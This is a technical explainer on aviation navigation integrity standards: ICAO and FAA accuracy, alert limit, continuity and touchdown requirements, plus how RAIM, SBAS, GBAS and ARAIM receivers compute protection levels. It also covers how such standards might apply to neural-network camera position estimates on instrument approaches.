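# Applying ILS and Satellite Navigation Integrity Requirements to Neural Network Position Estimates

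## What instrument approaches require of a navigation system

An instrument approach is a descent towards a runway that a pilot or autopilot flies by reference to instruments because cloud or fog hides the ground for some or all of the way. The traditional aid is the instrument landing system (ILS), which uses two radio transmitters at the runway. The localizer marks the extended centre line, and the other transmitter marks the glide path, a descent slope normally of 3 degrees. Satellite navigation can also guide an approach if an augmentation system broadcasts corrections and warnings for the satellites. Augmentation is either satellite-based (SBAS), which covers roughly a continent, or ground-based (GBAS), which serves a single airport. Regulators sort precision approaches into categories by how low the aircraft may go before the pilot needs to see the runway. In Category I, this decision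 height is nominally 60 m (200 ft). Category II goes down to 30 m, and Category III goes lower still and extends to automatic landing in fog.

Each navigation aid must meet numerical limits before an aircraft may follow it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes these limits in *Annex 10*, its standards for radio navigation aids. Engineers are now developing another source of position for the same descent, a neural network that estimates position from images taken by a camera on the aircraft. This system needs no ground transmitter or satellite signal. It would still have to satisfy rules written for radio aids, and it is far from obvious what those rules would require of it.

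In the vision system, a camera fixed to the airframe records an image of the runway ahead. The network returns the pixel coordinates of several keypoints, which are runway features such as the corners of the paved surface. An onboard database holds the surveyed coordinates of the same features. A geometric solver then computes the pose (the aircraft's position and orientation) from which the camera would have recorded the keypoints at those pixels. No pose fits perfectly, and the remaining mismatch is called the residual. From the pose, the flight computer calculates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the glide path. An ILS receiver also supplies these deviations, as angles. In some designs, the network outputs the pose directly, without keypoints.

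The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on low-visibility equipment, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, gives detailed criteria only for ILS and GBAS. It accepts other ways of establishing the flight path if the applicant can show that they are feasible, such as using a vision system to sense the runway's surface, lighting or markings. Because it gives no figures specific to camera systems, figures for a camera system have to be taken from the ILS or GBAS criteria.

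### The parameters, on one approach

An airliner might be descending a 3-degree path at 135 knots when its vision system reports a height of 60 m above the runway threshold. The path reaches that height about 860 m before the threshold. If the true height is 52 m, the **navigation system error**, which is the difference between the reported and true positions, is 8 m vertically.

**Accuracy** is the limit that the navigation system's error stays within 95% of the time. For a Category I satellite approach, the vertical limit is 4 to 6 m, so an error of 8 m falls in the other 5% and does not by itself violate the requirement. ICAO justifies the 95% figure by pilot acceptance, since it represents the errors that crews typically experience. The safety of the approach depends on the remaining parameters.

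ICAO's 95% accuracy requirement is stricter than it looks. It applies to every position sample in the worst satellite geometry for which the operator declares the system available, however rarely that geometry occurs. For a camera, the natural counterpart would be the worst light, weather and distance in its operating domain (the runways and conditions in which it is approved to work), so an average over a set of test images would not be enough. Satellite position errors also change slowly, so several minutes of flight may contain only a few independent samples. In the 5% of cases where the error exceeds the limit, it could therefore do so for the whole approach. An error caused by a badly worn runway marking would presumably persist in the same way.

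The **alert limit** is the largest tolerable position error for the operation. Suppose the vertical alert limit is 10 m, the strictest value for Category I. The 8 m error is within the limit and requires no warning. A 12 m error would exceed it, and the system would have to warn the crew within a fixed period, the **time-to-alert**, which is 6 seconds for Category I. At this speed the aircraft descends about 22 m and covers more than 400 m of ground in 6 seconds, so if the error began at a height of 60 m, the warning could come at about 38 m and still be on time.

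**Hazardously misleading information** occurs when the error exceeds the alert limit and no alert follows within the time-to-alert. The **integrity risk** is the probability of this happening, per approach or per landing. Both conditions must hold, so a 12 m error that exceeds the alert limit is not an integrity failure if the warning comes in time, and an 8 m error within the limit is not one even without a warning.

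**Continuity risk** is the probability that guidance is lost, including through false alarms, during an operation that began with it available. Suppose low sun shines into the camera lens when the aircraft is at a height of 80 m, the system flags its output as unreliable, and the crew breaks off the approach. The crew has lost guidance, even though the system never misled them. ICAO counts every alert during the approach as a loss of continuity, including alerts caused by rare behaviour without any fault, but it does not count outages that the operator predicted and announced beforehand. A designer can always reduce integrity risk by making the alarm more sensitive, but this increases continuity risk.

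**Availability** is the fraction of time the system can be used for the intended operation. A vision system approved only for daylight has poor availability but may have excellent continuity, since nobody begins an approach with it at night. The satellite requirement ranges from 0.99, which allows about 88 hours of outage a year, to 0.99999, which allows about 5 minutes. ICAO considers 0.99 the minimum for a practical system, but inadequate for replacing other navigation aids.

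### Satellite guidance up to Category I

The table gives ICAO's requirements for the three satellite approaches with a glide path. APV stands for approach with vertical guidance, which does not have to meet all the requirements for a precision approach. ICAO states integrity and continuity as probabilities of success, such as 1 − 2×10⁻⁷. The table shows the corresponding risks, in this case 2×10⁻⁷.

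| | APV-I | APV-II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal accuracy (95%) | 16 m | 16 m | 16 m |
| Vertical accuracy (95%) | 20 m | 8 m | 6 to 4 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 50 m | 20 m | 35 to 10 m |
| Integrity risk, per approach | 2×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁷ |
| Time-to-alert | 10 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Continuity risk, per 15 s | 8×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻⁶ |
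| Availability | 0.99 to 0.99999 | 0.99 to 0.99999 | 0.99 to 0.99999 |

These values are from the text as amended to November 2020. Amendment 95, which ICAO's governing council adopted on 25 March 2026 and which has applied since 26 November, does not change them. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026) lists only new definitions of area navigation and related terms, and the rewording they require.

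Only the vertical figures and the time-to-alert differ between the columns. The integrity risk is one in five million approaches in every column, so Category I is harder than APV-I mainly because the same risk applies to a much smaller vertical error.

The Category I column gives ranges for vertical accuracy and the alert limit. Several groups derived a vertical accuracy from the ILS standards, which they interpreted differently, and ICAO adopted the lowest result, 4 m, as the conservative end of the range. The 10 m alert limit is based on the performance of ILS monitors, judged by how a fault would affect the glide path at a height of 60 m. A system that uses this limit needs no further analysis of its error distribution. The 35 m limit is based on obstacle clearance. An aircraft with a constant vertical error of 35 m would still clear the obstacles, provided that the crew takes the decision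 height from an independent barometric altimeter. However, an aircraft can clear the obstacles without being in a position to land, so a system that uses any limit above 10 m needs its own safety analysis.

For that analysis ICAO grades vertical errors by their consequences. Up to 4 m, the approach is equivalent to ILS Category I. Between 4 and 10 m, either a safe landing or a go-around is to be expected. From 10 to 15 m the touchdown may suffer and the crew's workload may rise, and beyond 15 m the safety margin shrinks significantly in some configurations. One acceptable way to manage the risk follows from these grades:

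- without faults, the vertical error is below 4 m 95% of the time, and exceeds 10 m with a probability below 10⁻⁷ per approach at each location;
- with a system failure, the probability of an error above 15 m is below 10⁻⁵, counting both how often the failure occurs and how often the monitor misses it.

A system can meet the 95% accuracy requirement and still produce 10 m errors too often. Suppose that its fault-free error is Gaussian with zero mean and just meets the 4 m requirement. The standard deviation is then 2.04 m, so a 10 m error is 4.9 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian error is at least that large about once in a million draws. With one independent error per approach, that is ten times the permitted probability. An error distribution with heavier tails would exceed the limit by more.

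ICAO applies the integrity requirement to each landing. If the specific risk on a given approach is known to be too high, the aircraft should not fly it. Satellite receivers enforce this with a protection level, a bound on the position error that they compute in flight and compare with the alert limit. The continuity requirement for these approaches is an average over time, so the risk on a particular approach may exceed it. Designers of a camera system could therefore average a high risk of lost approaches at dusk with a lower risk at noon, but they could not do the same with the risk of misleading position estimates.

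The other provision limits the scope of the satellite figures to the "signal in space", which means the satellites and augmentation combined with a hypothetical receiver that never fails. Real receivers can fail and output misleading positions, but ICAO excludes those failures from the figures. A vision system has no such division. Everything except the runway and the survey behind the database is on board, and the lens, network, solver and processor have to share a single allowance. So 2×10⁻⁷ per approach is a sensible working target for a camera at Category I, but it is borrowed from satellite navigation, and a regulator could reasonably set another.

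### ILS monitors and service levels

ILS relies for protection on a ground monitor that measures the transmitted beam. The receiver does not calculate an alert limit. If the mean course line of the localizer moves too far from the runway centre line, the monitor sends a warning to the control points and either stops the transmission or removes the guidance from it. The permitted shift at the threshold is 10.5 m for Category I (or less, if a separate limit on the signal is tighter), 7.5 m for Category II and 6 m for Category III. The guidance must also shut off if the monitor fails.

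A localizer may be outside its limits for at most 10 seconds in Category I, 5 in Category II and 2 in Category III. ICAO recommends 2 seconds for Category II and 1 second for Category III where practicable. These totals include repeated excursions, periods with no signal and the time taken to switch to the standby transmitter. After the time runs out, nobody should try to restore the service for about 20 seconds. The airliner above descends 36 m in 10 seconds and 7 m in 2 seconds.

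A separate scale grades how reliably a localizer keeps to all this:

- **Level 1:** the operator has not demonstrated integrity and continuity, or the localizer falls short of Level 2.
- **Level 2:** the probability of false guidance is no more than 1×10⁻⁷ in any one landing, and the probability of losing the signal is below 4×10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds, equivalent to 1,000 hours between outages.
- **Level 3:** false guidance, no more than 0.5×10⁻⁹ in any one landing; loss of signal, below 2×10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds, or 2,000 hours between outages.
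- **Level 4:** the same integrity as Level 3; loss of signal, below 2×10⁻⁶ in any 30 seconds, or 4,000 hours between outages.

The lowest weather in which aircraft may use an ILS depends on its performance category, its level (which is separate from the category), and the aircraft, crew and runway. But people usually have 0.5×10⁻⁹, or one landing in two billion, in mind when they compare a new landing aid with ILS. Nobody arrives at this figure by counting landings, and the discussion of testing explains how operators demonstrate it.

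ICAO chose the satellite integrity figure to be consistent with ILS. The arithmetic supports this if we assume the glide path transmitter meets the same Level 2 figures as the localizer. Two transmitters at 1×10⁻⁷ each then total 2×10⁻⁷ per landing, and two at 4×10⁻⁶ each total 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds.

The requirements for ILS and satellite navigation have similar numbers but rest on different kinds of evidence. ILS errors are fairly repeatable, so an inspection aircraft can measure them over a short period and the operator can assume they won't change. ILS monitors also measure their parameters with very little uncertainty. Satellite navigation errors change over hours and some of the monitors are noisy, so ICAO relies more on analysis and on characterizing the errors. Airports also control the surroundings of an ILS. They keep vehicles and aircraft out of a critical area around the antennas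 whenever the system is in use, because reflections can bend the beam. The image of a runway changes with sun angle, rain, snow and rubber deposits, few of which anyone can control. In this respect a camera is much closer to satellite navigation than to ILS, and one good inspection flight would prove little about how it would perform over the next month.

### Navigation error and flying error

All the figures so far concern the navigation system error. An aircraft can also be in the wrong place because the pilot or autopilot did not follow the guidance closely. The distance between the indicated position and the intended path is the **flight technical error**. If the instruments show the aircraft 2 m right of the centre line when it is really 9 m right, the flight technical error is 2 m and the navigation system error is 7 m. The two errors could cancel if they were in opposite directions.

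The FAA's tracking requirements for Category III limit flight technical error. From 300 ft down to touchdown, the aircraft should stay within 25 microamps of the indicated course 95% of the time. Microamps measure the current that drives the deviation needle, which reaches full scale at 150 microamps. On a localizer of nominal width, full scale is about 105 m at the threshold, so the tolerance there is about 17.5 m. Vertically, the aircraft should stay within 35 microamps or 12 ft (3.7 m) of the indicated path, whichever is greater, until the flare, when the pilot or autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent before touchdown.

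An autopilot can hold the needle in the centre all the way down even if the guidance leads away from the runway, so a centred needle shows only that the aircraft is following the indicated path. To measure the navigation system error, a test needs an independent and more accurate record of the aircraft's true position.

### Categories II and III: where the wheels touch

ICAO's table of satellite navigation requirements ends at Category I approaches. For years, a note to the table listed the Category II and III requirements as under review. The marked-up text in the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *Amendment to Philippine Civil Aviation Regulations* (2020) shows that Amendment 91 replaced that wording with a reference to "lower level" requirements that apply in addition to those in the table.

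These requirements are lower-level because they govern parts of the system, such as the range measurement to each satellite, and set no separate limit on the final position. For the GBAS service that supports Category III, ICAO requires at least the Category I position accuracy and adds limits on the error in each range. It also limits the probability that the monitor raises no alarm when a fault is present (the missed-detection probability), and this limit depends on the size of the range error. Below 200 ft, the receiver must raise an alert or change to another type of service if it gets no correction message for 1.5 seconds. Higher up, the limit is 3.5 seconds. None of these requirements can be readily applied to a camera, because a camera doesn't measure ranges.

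The rest of the argument moves to the aircraft. The manufacturer has to show where it touches down, with the navigation error as one input among many. The FAA's limits come in two sets:

| Event | Maximum probability, no faults | Maximum probability, given an undetected satellite or ground fault |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 ft (60 m) beyond the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ beyond 2,700 ft (823 m) | 10⁻⁵ beyond 3,000 ft (900 m) |
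| Outer landing gear more than 70 ft (21 m) from the centre line | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Sink rate at the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Dangerous bank angle, such as a wing tip touching the ground | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

For the fault-free set, the applicant varies wind, turbulence, weight, centre of gravity, approach speed and runway slope according to their expected distributions, usually in simulation, and includes normal guidance errors. These limits therefore cover the combined effects of navigation system error, flight technical error and the flare.

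The faulted set is probably the harder of the two to meet, although it looks easier by a factor of ten, because it is conditional on the fault. The applicant must assume that the fault has happened, with an error that may stay constant through the approach and landing, and may take no credit for its rarity. Only the monitor's chance of catching the fault counts in the applicant's favour. If the same rule applied to vision, a developer would have to assume that the network had already misplaced a runway corner, by any amount, and then show that at most one such landing in 100,000 ends outside the limits. What would count as a fault in a network is disputed.

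The lateral limit also shows why Category I figures cannot simply be applied all the way to the ground. It assumes a runway 150 ft (about 45 m) wide and leaves the outer tyre 5 ft inside the runway edge. If an aircraft's outer wheels are 5 m from its centre line, about 16 m remain for all errors combined. The Category I horizontal alert limit is 40 m, so the whole aircraft could be beside the runway without an alert. This is tolerable only because the pilot looks out at a height of 60 m and steers by eye from there.

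### Per landing, per 15 seconds, per hour

The requirements use three different units of exposure, so similar numbers can represent very different risks. The integrity risk allowed for an approach is 2×10⁻⁷. Spread evenly over the last 150 seconds of flight, this is a rate of 4.8×10⁻⁶ per hour. If all of it falls in the final 15 seconds, the rate is 4.8×10⁻⁵ per hour. Averaged over a two-hour flight that ends in one landing, it is 1×10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The same requirement yields rates that differ by a factor of 480 depending on the period used, which authors often don't state.

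For en route satellite navigation, ICAO allows an integrity risk of 1×10⁻⁷ per hour. This is tighter than a single aircraft would need, because one faulty signal can mislead many aircraft at once. Under separate rules for aircraft equipment, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which by convention means about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This figure is easy to confuse with the ILS figure of 0.5×10⁻⁹ per landing, which is a different requirement.

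Continuity requirements can be misread in the same way. The localizer figure is 2×10⁻⁶ for both Level 3 and Level 4, but it applies over 15 seconds at Level 3 and 30 seconds at Level 4, so Level 4 permits half the failure rate. The satellite figure of 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds amounts to one loss of continuity in about 520 hours of operation.

ICAO bases the periods on the critical part of a Category III landing. For vertical guidance, this is the descent from 200 ft to 50 ft, nominally 15 seconds. For lateral guidance, it runs from 200 ft until the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed, nominally 30 seconds. The integrity requirement covers "any one landing" rather than only those seconds, because a fault can begin earlier, grow slowly and become dangerous only near the ground.

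Converting a failure rate from one unit to another, such as from hours to approaches, assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate, as they roughly do in a transmitter with ageing components. A network's errors depend instead on what is in front of the camera. Ten hours of cruise add nothing to the risk, while one runway with low sun behind it may add a great deal, so the approach is the natural unit for a vision system. Counting by image is no better than counting by hour. At ten images a second, a 150-second approach produces 1,500 position estimates, but if a patch of snow hides the same runway corner in all of them, that counts as a single failure.

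## How satellite navigation receivers compute protection levels

An aircraft in flight has no independent record of its true position, so a satellite receiver cannot measure its own error. Instead, it computes a protection level from the satellite geometry, the expected size of the measurement errors and the faults that might be present. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver flags the guidance as unavailable, even if the actual error is less than a metre.

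Receivers compute protection levels in four main ways. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) compares the receiver's own measurements with one another. Ground stations do most of the checking for SBAS and GBAS. Advanced RAIM (ARAIM), which is still in development, checks on board but uses fault statistics supplied from the ground. RAIM has the simplest mathematics, and proposals for monitoring a camera draw on it more than on the others.

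### The RAIM protection level

A GPS receiver finds its range to each satellite by timing a signal. An error in the receiver's clock shifts every range by the same amount, so the receiver has to solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and the clock error. RAIM depends on having more measurements than unknowns. According to *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016), a receiver needs four satellites to compute a position, five to detect a fault in one of them, and six to exclude the faulty one.

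The receiver starts from an approximate position, subtracts the ranges it would expect there, and divides each difference by the standard deviation of its noise. The result is a linear model:

z = Hx + v + f

Here z lists the n scaled measurements and x the m unknowns, and the matrix H gives the change in each measurement for a small change in each unknown. The noise v is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 after the scaling. The vector f holds the faults, and is zero if nothing is wrong. The least-squares estimate of the unknowns is

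x̂ = H†z, where H† = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ.

Substituting the model into this gives the error of the estimate, x̂ − x = H†(v + f). The receiver cannot compute this error because it does not have v or f. It can compute the residual:

r = z − Hx̂ = (I − HH†)(v + f)

The two expressions divide the fault into two parts. One part, HH†f, has the same effect on the measurements as a change in position or clock error, so it shifts the least-squares estimate and doesn't appear in the residual. The other part, (I − HH†)f, matches no possible position or clock error, so it appears in the residual and doesn't shift the estimate. A monitor can therefore measure only the harmless part of a fault, and must estimate from it how large the harmful part might be.

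The designer first sets an alarm threshold τ that noise alone exceeds no more often than the false-alarm share of the continuity budget allows. Without a fault, the squared length of r follows a chi-squared distribution with n − m degrees of freedom, which is used to calculate τ. A fault changes this to a non-central chi-squared distribution with non-centrality λ², where λ is the length of the fault's visible part. A larger λ shifts the distribution further to the right, so the residual is less likely to stay below τ.

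Next comes the **slope**, which is the position error that a fault causes divided by the length of its visible part. For coordinate j,

g = |eⱼᵀH†f| / ‖(I − HH†)f‖,

where eⱼ picks out that coordinate. Doubling the fault doubles both quantities, so the slope depends on the geometry and on which measurement is faulty, but not on the size of the fault. A steep slope means that a fault can move the position a long way and barely disturb the residual. If several measurements are faulty at once, the slope also depends on the proportions between their errors, and the receiver uses the worst combination.

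The designer then divides the integrity budget reserved for faults by the prior probability that a fault is present. The result is the missed-detection probability that the monitor can afford. Let λ̄ be the value of λ at which the monitor misses a fault with exactly this probability. The protection level is

PL = g λ̄ + kσ,

with g the steepest slope among the faults considered. The first term converts the largest fault that might plausibly escape the monitor into a position error. The second allows for noise: σ is the standard deviation of the estimated coordinate, and k is the Gaussian multiplier for the fault-free share of the budget. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, use this form, taking the slope from Joerger, Chan and Pervan (2014), in *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM*. The size of the residual on the day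 does not enter the formula. Once the residual has passed the test, a tiny one and one just under the threshold give the same protection level.

### A worked example

Joerger and Pervan illustrate their methods with the smallest useful case, three measurements of one unknown. Suppose three instruments each measure an aircraft's height with a noise standard deviation of 1 m. Least squares estimates the height as the average of the three measurements, and the standard deviation σ of this estimate is 1/√3, or 0.58 m.

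If one instrument reads too high by f, the average rises by f/3. The residuals are 2f/3 for the faulty instrument and −f/3 for each of the others, and they form a vector of length 0.82f. The slope is therefore 0.33/0.82, or 0.41.

In this example, the false-alarm budget is 10⁻⁵ and the integrity budget is 10⁻⁷, with the latter split equally between faults and fault-free noise. Each instrument has a prior fault probability of 10⁻⁵. With two degrees of freedom, the threshold τ is 4.80. The allowed missed-detection probability is 5×10⁻⁸ / 3×10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 600, which gives λ̄ = 7.65. This corresponds to an instrument error of 9.4 m, which would shift the average by 3.12 m. The noise term, with k = 5.45, adds 3.15 m.

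The table shows what happens as instruments are taken away.

| Instruments | Slope | λ̄ | Fault term | Noise term | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 7.65 | 3.12 m | 3.15 m | 6.27 m |
| 2 | 0.71 | 7.22 | 5.11 m | 3.85 m | 8.96 m |
| 1 | none | none | unbounded | 5.45 m | none |

Two instruments would barely meet a vertical alert limit of 10 m. With one instrument there is no residual, so a fault could cause an error of any size. Noise matters as much as redundancy. If the standard deviation were 2 m, the protection levels would double, and the system with three instruments would be unavailable because its protection level of 12.5 m would exceed the alert limit.

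### Why the bound needs a restriction on faults

Suppose all three instruments read 50 m too high, perhaps because someone set the same wrong reference pressure in each. The average is then 50 m too high, but the residual is zero. The same can happen with any number of measurements, because some set of errors always changes the measurements in the same way as a change in position. If such errors have no size limit, the only valid protection level is infinite.

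RAIM can compute a finite protection level because it covers only a list of fault hypotheses, each with a prior probability. The original version usually assumes that at most one satellite is faulty. The total probability of all unlisted faults must fit within the integrity budget.

The prior fault probabilities therefore affect the protection level in two ways. Raising the fault probability of each instrument in the example from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ means the monitor must miss fewer faults, but this increases the protection level against a single fault only from 6.3 to 6.8 m. The much larger effect is that pairs of faults are no longer negligible. If faults are independent, the probability that two of the three instruments are faulty rises from 3×10⁻¹⁰ to 3×10⁻⁶, which is thirty times the whole integrity budget. The list of faults must then include pairs, whose slope is twice as steep, and with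 the same missed-detection probability the protection level becomes 10.4 m. If the faults share a cause, multiplying their probabilities is wrong, and the receiver cannot detect this from its residuals.

### SBAS: the ground supplies the standard deviation

The SBAS vertical protection level in ICAO's *Annex 10* is much shorter:

VPL = 5.33 σᵥ, where σᵥ² = Σ sᵢ²σᵢ²

The factor sᵢ is the change in calculated height for a 1 m error in the range to satellite i. The variance σᵢ² combines the uncertainty left in the satellite's orbit and clock after correction, the uncertainty in the ionospheric delay, an allowance for delay in the lower atmosphere, and receiver noise and signal reflections. The ground system broadcasts the data for the first two. The magnitude of a Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁷. For the protection level to stay below the 35 m alert limit,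 σᵥ must be under 6.6 m, and for the 10 m limit, under 1.9 m.

There is no fault term or slope because the ground network detects the faults. Its reference stations are at surveyed points, so they can compare each measured range with the true one and catch errors that an aircraft's least-squares fit would absorb. The network must warn users in time. The standard deviations it broadcasts must overbound the true errors, including those in the tails, and be large enough to cover any fault that its monitors could have missed.

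This makes the aircraft's calculation trivial, but it also means that a single decision on the ground can affect every user. The FAA (2026) reported that a detector for extreme ionospheric storms tripped on 21 January in WAAS, the North American SBAS. Aircraft lost vertical guidance over the entire service area for an extended period, although non-precision approaches were unaffected. The detector protected integrity but reduced continuity and availability.

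### GBAS: a separate case for a failed ground receiver

A GBAS station has several reference receivers at one airport, usually four, and broadcasts the average of their corrections. A fault in one of these receivers would contaminate the average. The aircraft therefore computes one protection level for the fault-free case and one for the failure of each reference receiver, and uses the largest. With four receivers, the vertical formulas are approximately

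fault-free: VPL = 5.85 σ

receiver j faulty: VPL = |Bⱼ| + 2.88 σⱼ

To find Bⱼ, the station works out how much each satellite's correction would change if it left receiver j out of the average. It broadcasts these differences, and the aircraft converts them into a height error. The standard deviation σⱼ is slightly larger than σ because it assumes one fewer receiver. The multiplier is much smaller because receiver failures are improbable, so the bound can allow a higher chance of excessive noise during a failure and still meet the same overall risk limit. If σ is 1 m, the fault-free level is 5.9 m. If one receiver disagrees with the others enough to give a Bⱼ of 4 m, and σⱼ is 1.1 m, the protection level rises to 7.2 m.

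Here, unlike in RAIM, the bound directly includes the size of the disagreement. But the formulas cover only one of the three fault classes that Murphy, Harris and colleagues identify in *Fault Modeling for GBAS Airworthiness Assessments*. For the other two, satellite failures and ionospheric anomalies, GBAS relies mainly on ground monitors, along with a separate bound for errors in a satellite's broadcast orbit.

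GAST D, the GBAS service designed for Category III, needs more protection against both. Its receiver smooths the ranges separately over 30 and 100 seconds and computes a position from each result. A steep change in ionospheric delay makes the two positions differ, and the receiver adds their difference to the fault-free protection level. The receiver also rejects any satellite geometry in which an error in a single range would affect the position too much.

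Screening lets a manufacturer bound the effect of a fault. Murphy and colleagues model a fault as a range error that grows steadily, crosses the monitor's threshold, and continues to grow until the system removes it. With a threshold of 2 m, growth of 1 m per second, and removal 1.5 seconds after the crossing, the error peaks at 3.5 m. In a geometry with sᵢ = 2, the height error is then 7 m. The manufacturer feeds such errors into its landing simulations. Ionospheric anomalies are assessed separately because their prior probability "cannot be well quantified". So even satellite navigation has a recognised hazard without a trustworthy prior, and engineers deal with it by assuming that it will occur.

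### ARAIM: many fault hypotheses, each with its own position

RAIM provides only horizontal guidance, where misleading information has less severe consequences. Working Group C, a joint EU and US body, wrote in its *ARAIM milestone 2 report* that vertical guidance raises the severity from "major" to "hazardous". The group intends ARAIM to use two frequencies and several constellations to support LPV-200, a satellite approach with a 200 ft decision height and a 35 m vertical alert limit. Using more satellites means considering more faults, including one that affects a whole constellation at once.

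*Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2012) gives an early version of the method, and the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019) gives a later reference version. The ground segment supplies five parameters: two standard deviations for each satellite's orbit and clock error (one for integrity, and one for accuracy and continuity), the largest expected constant bias, the probability that the satellite is faulty, and the probability of a constellation-wide fault.

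The receiver builds its list of fault hypotheses from the fault probabilities of the satellites and constellations. Twenty satellites in two constellations give 22 possible fault events, which can combine in more than four million ways. The receiver starts with single faults and adds larger combinations until the total probability of those left out falls below 8×10⁻⁸. If the fault probability is 10⁻⁵ for each satellite and 10⁻⁴ for each constellation, the 22 single events are enough, because the remaining combinations have a total probability of about 7×10⁻⁸. The receiver subtracts this total from its integrity budget.

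For each hypothesis k, the receiver computes a second position without the suspect satellites and compares it with the position from all of them. This is **solution separation**. If any pair of positions differs by more than a threshold Tₖ, the test fails. If all pass, the receiver finds the vertical protection level that solves this equation (shown here without the small constant biases):

2Q(VPL/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((VPL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = integrity budget for height

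Q(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds u, pₖ is the prior probability of hypothesis k, and σ₀ and σₖ are the standard deviations of the full and reduced positions. The sum works because, if hypothesis k is true, the reduced position contains no faulty data, so only noise affects it. The full position passed the test, so it lies within Tₖ of the reduced one. It can therefore be wrong by more than VPL only if noise has moved the reduced position by more than VPL − Tₖ.

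With the same instruments, budgets and priors, this method gives a protection level of 3.8 m for the three height instruments, compared with 6.3 m from the RAIM formula. Joerger and Pervan show that, for single faults, the separations contain the same information as the residual, and only the alarm boundary changes, from a circle to a hexagon. Most of the difference in protection level comes from how the two methods combine noise with faults. The RAIM formula adds a one-in-20-million noise error to a worst-case undetected fault, while the ARAIM equation multiplies the probability of the noise by that of the fault. A protection level is an upper limit that depends on the method, so two correct methods can give different answers about whether an approach is available.

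The reference algorithm also includes a chi-squared test on the residual. This test adds no protection against the listed faults, but if it fails while every separation test passes, a fault outside the list has probably occurred. The receiver must then treat the protection level as invalid and may not exclude a satellite to try to repair the solution. LPV-200 requires two more checks, because a protection level below 35 m does not guarantee that errors are usually small. The standard deviation of height must be at most 1.87 m, which satisfies both ICAO's 4 m and 10 m criteria. The largest separation threshold among faults with a prior probability of 10⁻⁵ or more must be below 15 m.

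If a separation test fails, the receiver may look for a consistent subset of satellites and continue with that. This helps continuity, which would otherwise suffer as more satellites bring more faults. But the receiver might exclude a healthy satellite and keep the faulty one. In one scheme, the receiver divides its integrity budget equally among all the exclusions it might attempt and the case of no exclusion. With 20 possible exclusions, each case gets one twenty-first of the budget, which raises the protection level.

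### Where the fault probabilities come from

The priors are no more reliable than the records used to estimate them. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and colleagues, 2019) begins by defining a satellite as faulty when its range error, at the worst-placed user, exceeds a fixed multiple of a stated accuracy figure. Anyone with the tracking data can check whether this happened without relying on judgement.

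Walter and colleagues counted five GPS satellite faults in 11 years, with none since 2012. For k faults in a period T, they estimate the rate as (k + ½)/T, where the extra half allows for the small sample. Thirty satellites over 11 years provide 2.9 million satellite-hours, so the rate is about 2×10⁻⁶ per hour. To be more cautious, they also calculate the rate for the worst three-year window, which is 5.7×10⁻⁶ per hour, but they do not assume a rate below the 10⁻⁵ per hour that the GPS operator has committed to. A fault lasts about an hour before users receive a warning, so the probability that a given satellite is faulty at any moment is about 10⁻⁵.

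The rate of constellation-wide faults is harder to estimate. GPS had none in those 11 years. Walter and colleagues add one imaginary fault to the count as a safeguard, which puts the estimated rate below 2×10⁻⁵ per hour, but they still recommend a prior of 10⁻⁴ for vertical guidance. With the same safeguard, validating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would take more than 17 years without a fault.

Walter and colleagues' results for GLONASS, the Russian constellation, show how the approach can fail. GLONASS averaged about 37 satellite faults a year, but it had 2 in 2015 and 31 in 2016. Some satellites failed again soon after recovering, which violates the assumption that faults are independent and arrive at a constant rate. Walter and colleagues would not endorse the draft GLONASS figure because they doubted that past data predicted future performance. This unpredictability is a more serious problem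 than a high fault rate, because a receiver can allow for a high rate if it is stable.

Good priors also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) explains the tests in the draft standard for horizontal ARAIM, which requires an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Demonstrating that directly would take over 300 million simulated hours. Because the total fault probability is about 1.2×10⁻³, the tests inject faults and require a failure probability of at most 8.3×10⁻⁵ under these conditions, which takes about 380,000 trials. However, the trials test only the algorithm, and the roughly 800-fold reduction depends entirely on the fault probability drawn from the satellite record.

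### The four methods compared

| | Who supplies the error model | Who detects faults | Evidence for the fault priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIM | Fixed assumptions about GPS, built into the receiver standard | The receiver | GPS commitments and over 20 years of service |
| SBAS | The ground network, through broadcast corrections and uncertainties | The ground network | The provider's safety analysis and monitoring; the receiver uses no priors |
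| GBAS | The airport station, with airborne noise models | The station; in GAST D, also the receiver | Safety analysis of the station and satellite records; the ionosphere has no reliable prior |
| ARAIM | The ground, in parameters it can update | The receiver | Operators' commitments, checked against years of satellite tracking |

In all four cases, someone other than the aircraft operator has spent years monitoring the signal sources for faults, and the same few dozen satellites serve every user. Bruvik and colleagues note that no comparable fault record exists for a network that locates runway keypoints.

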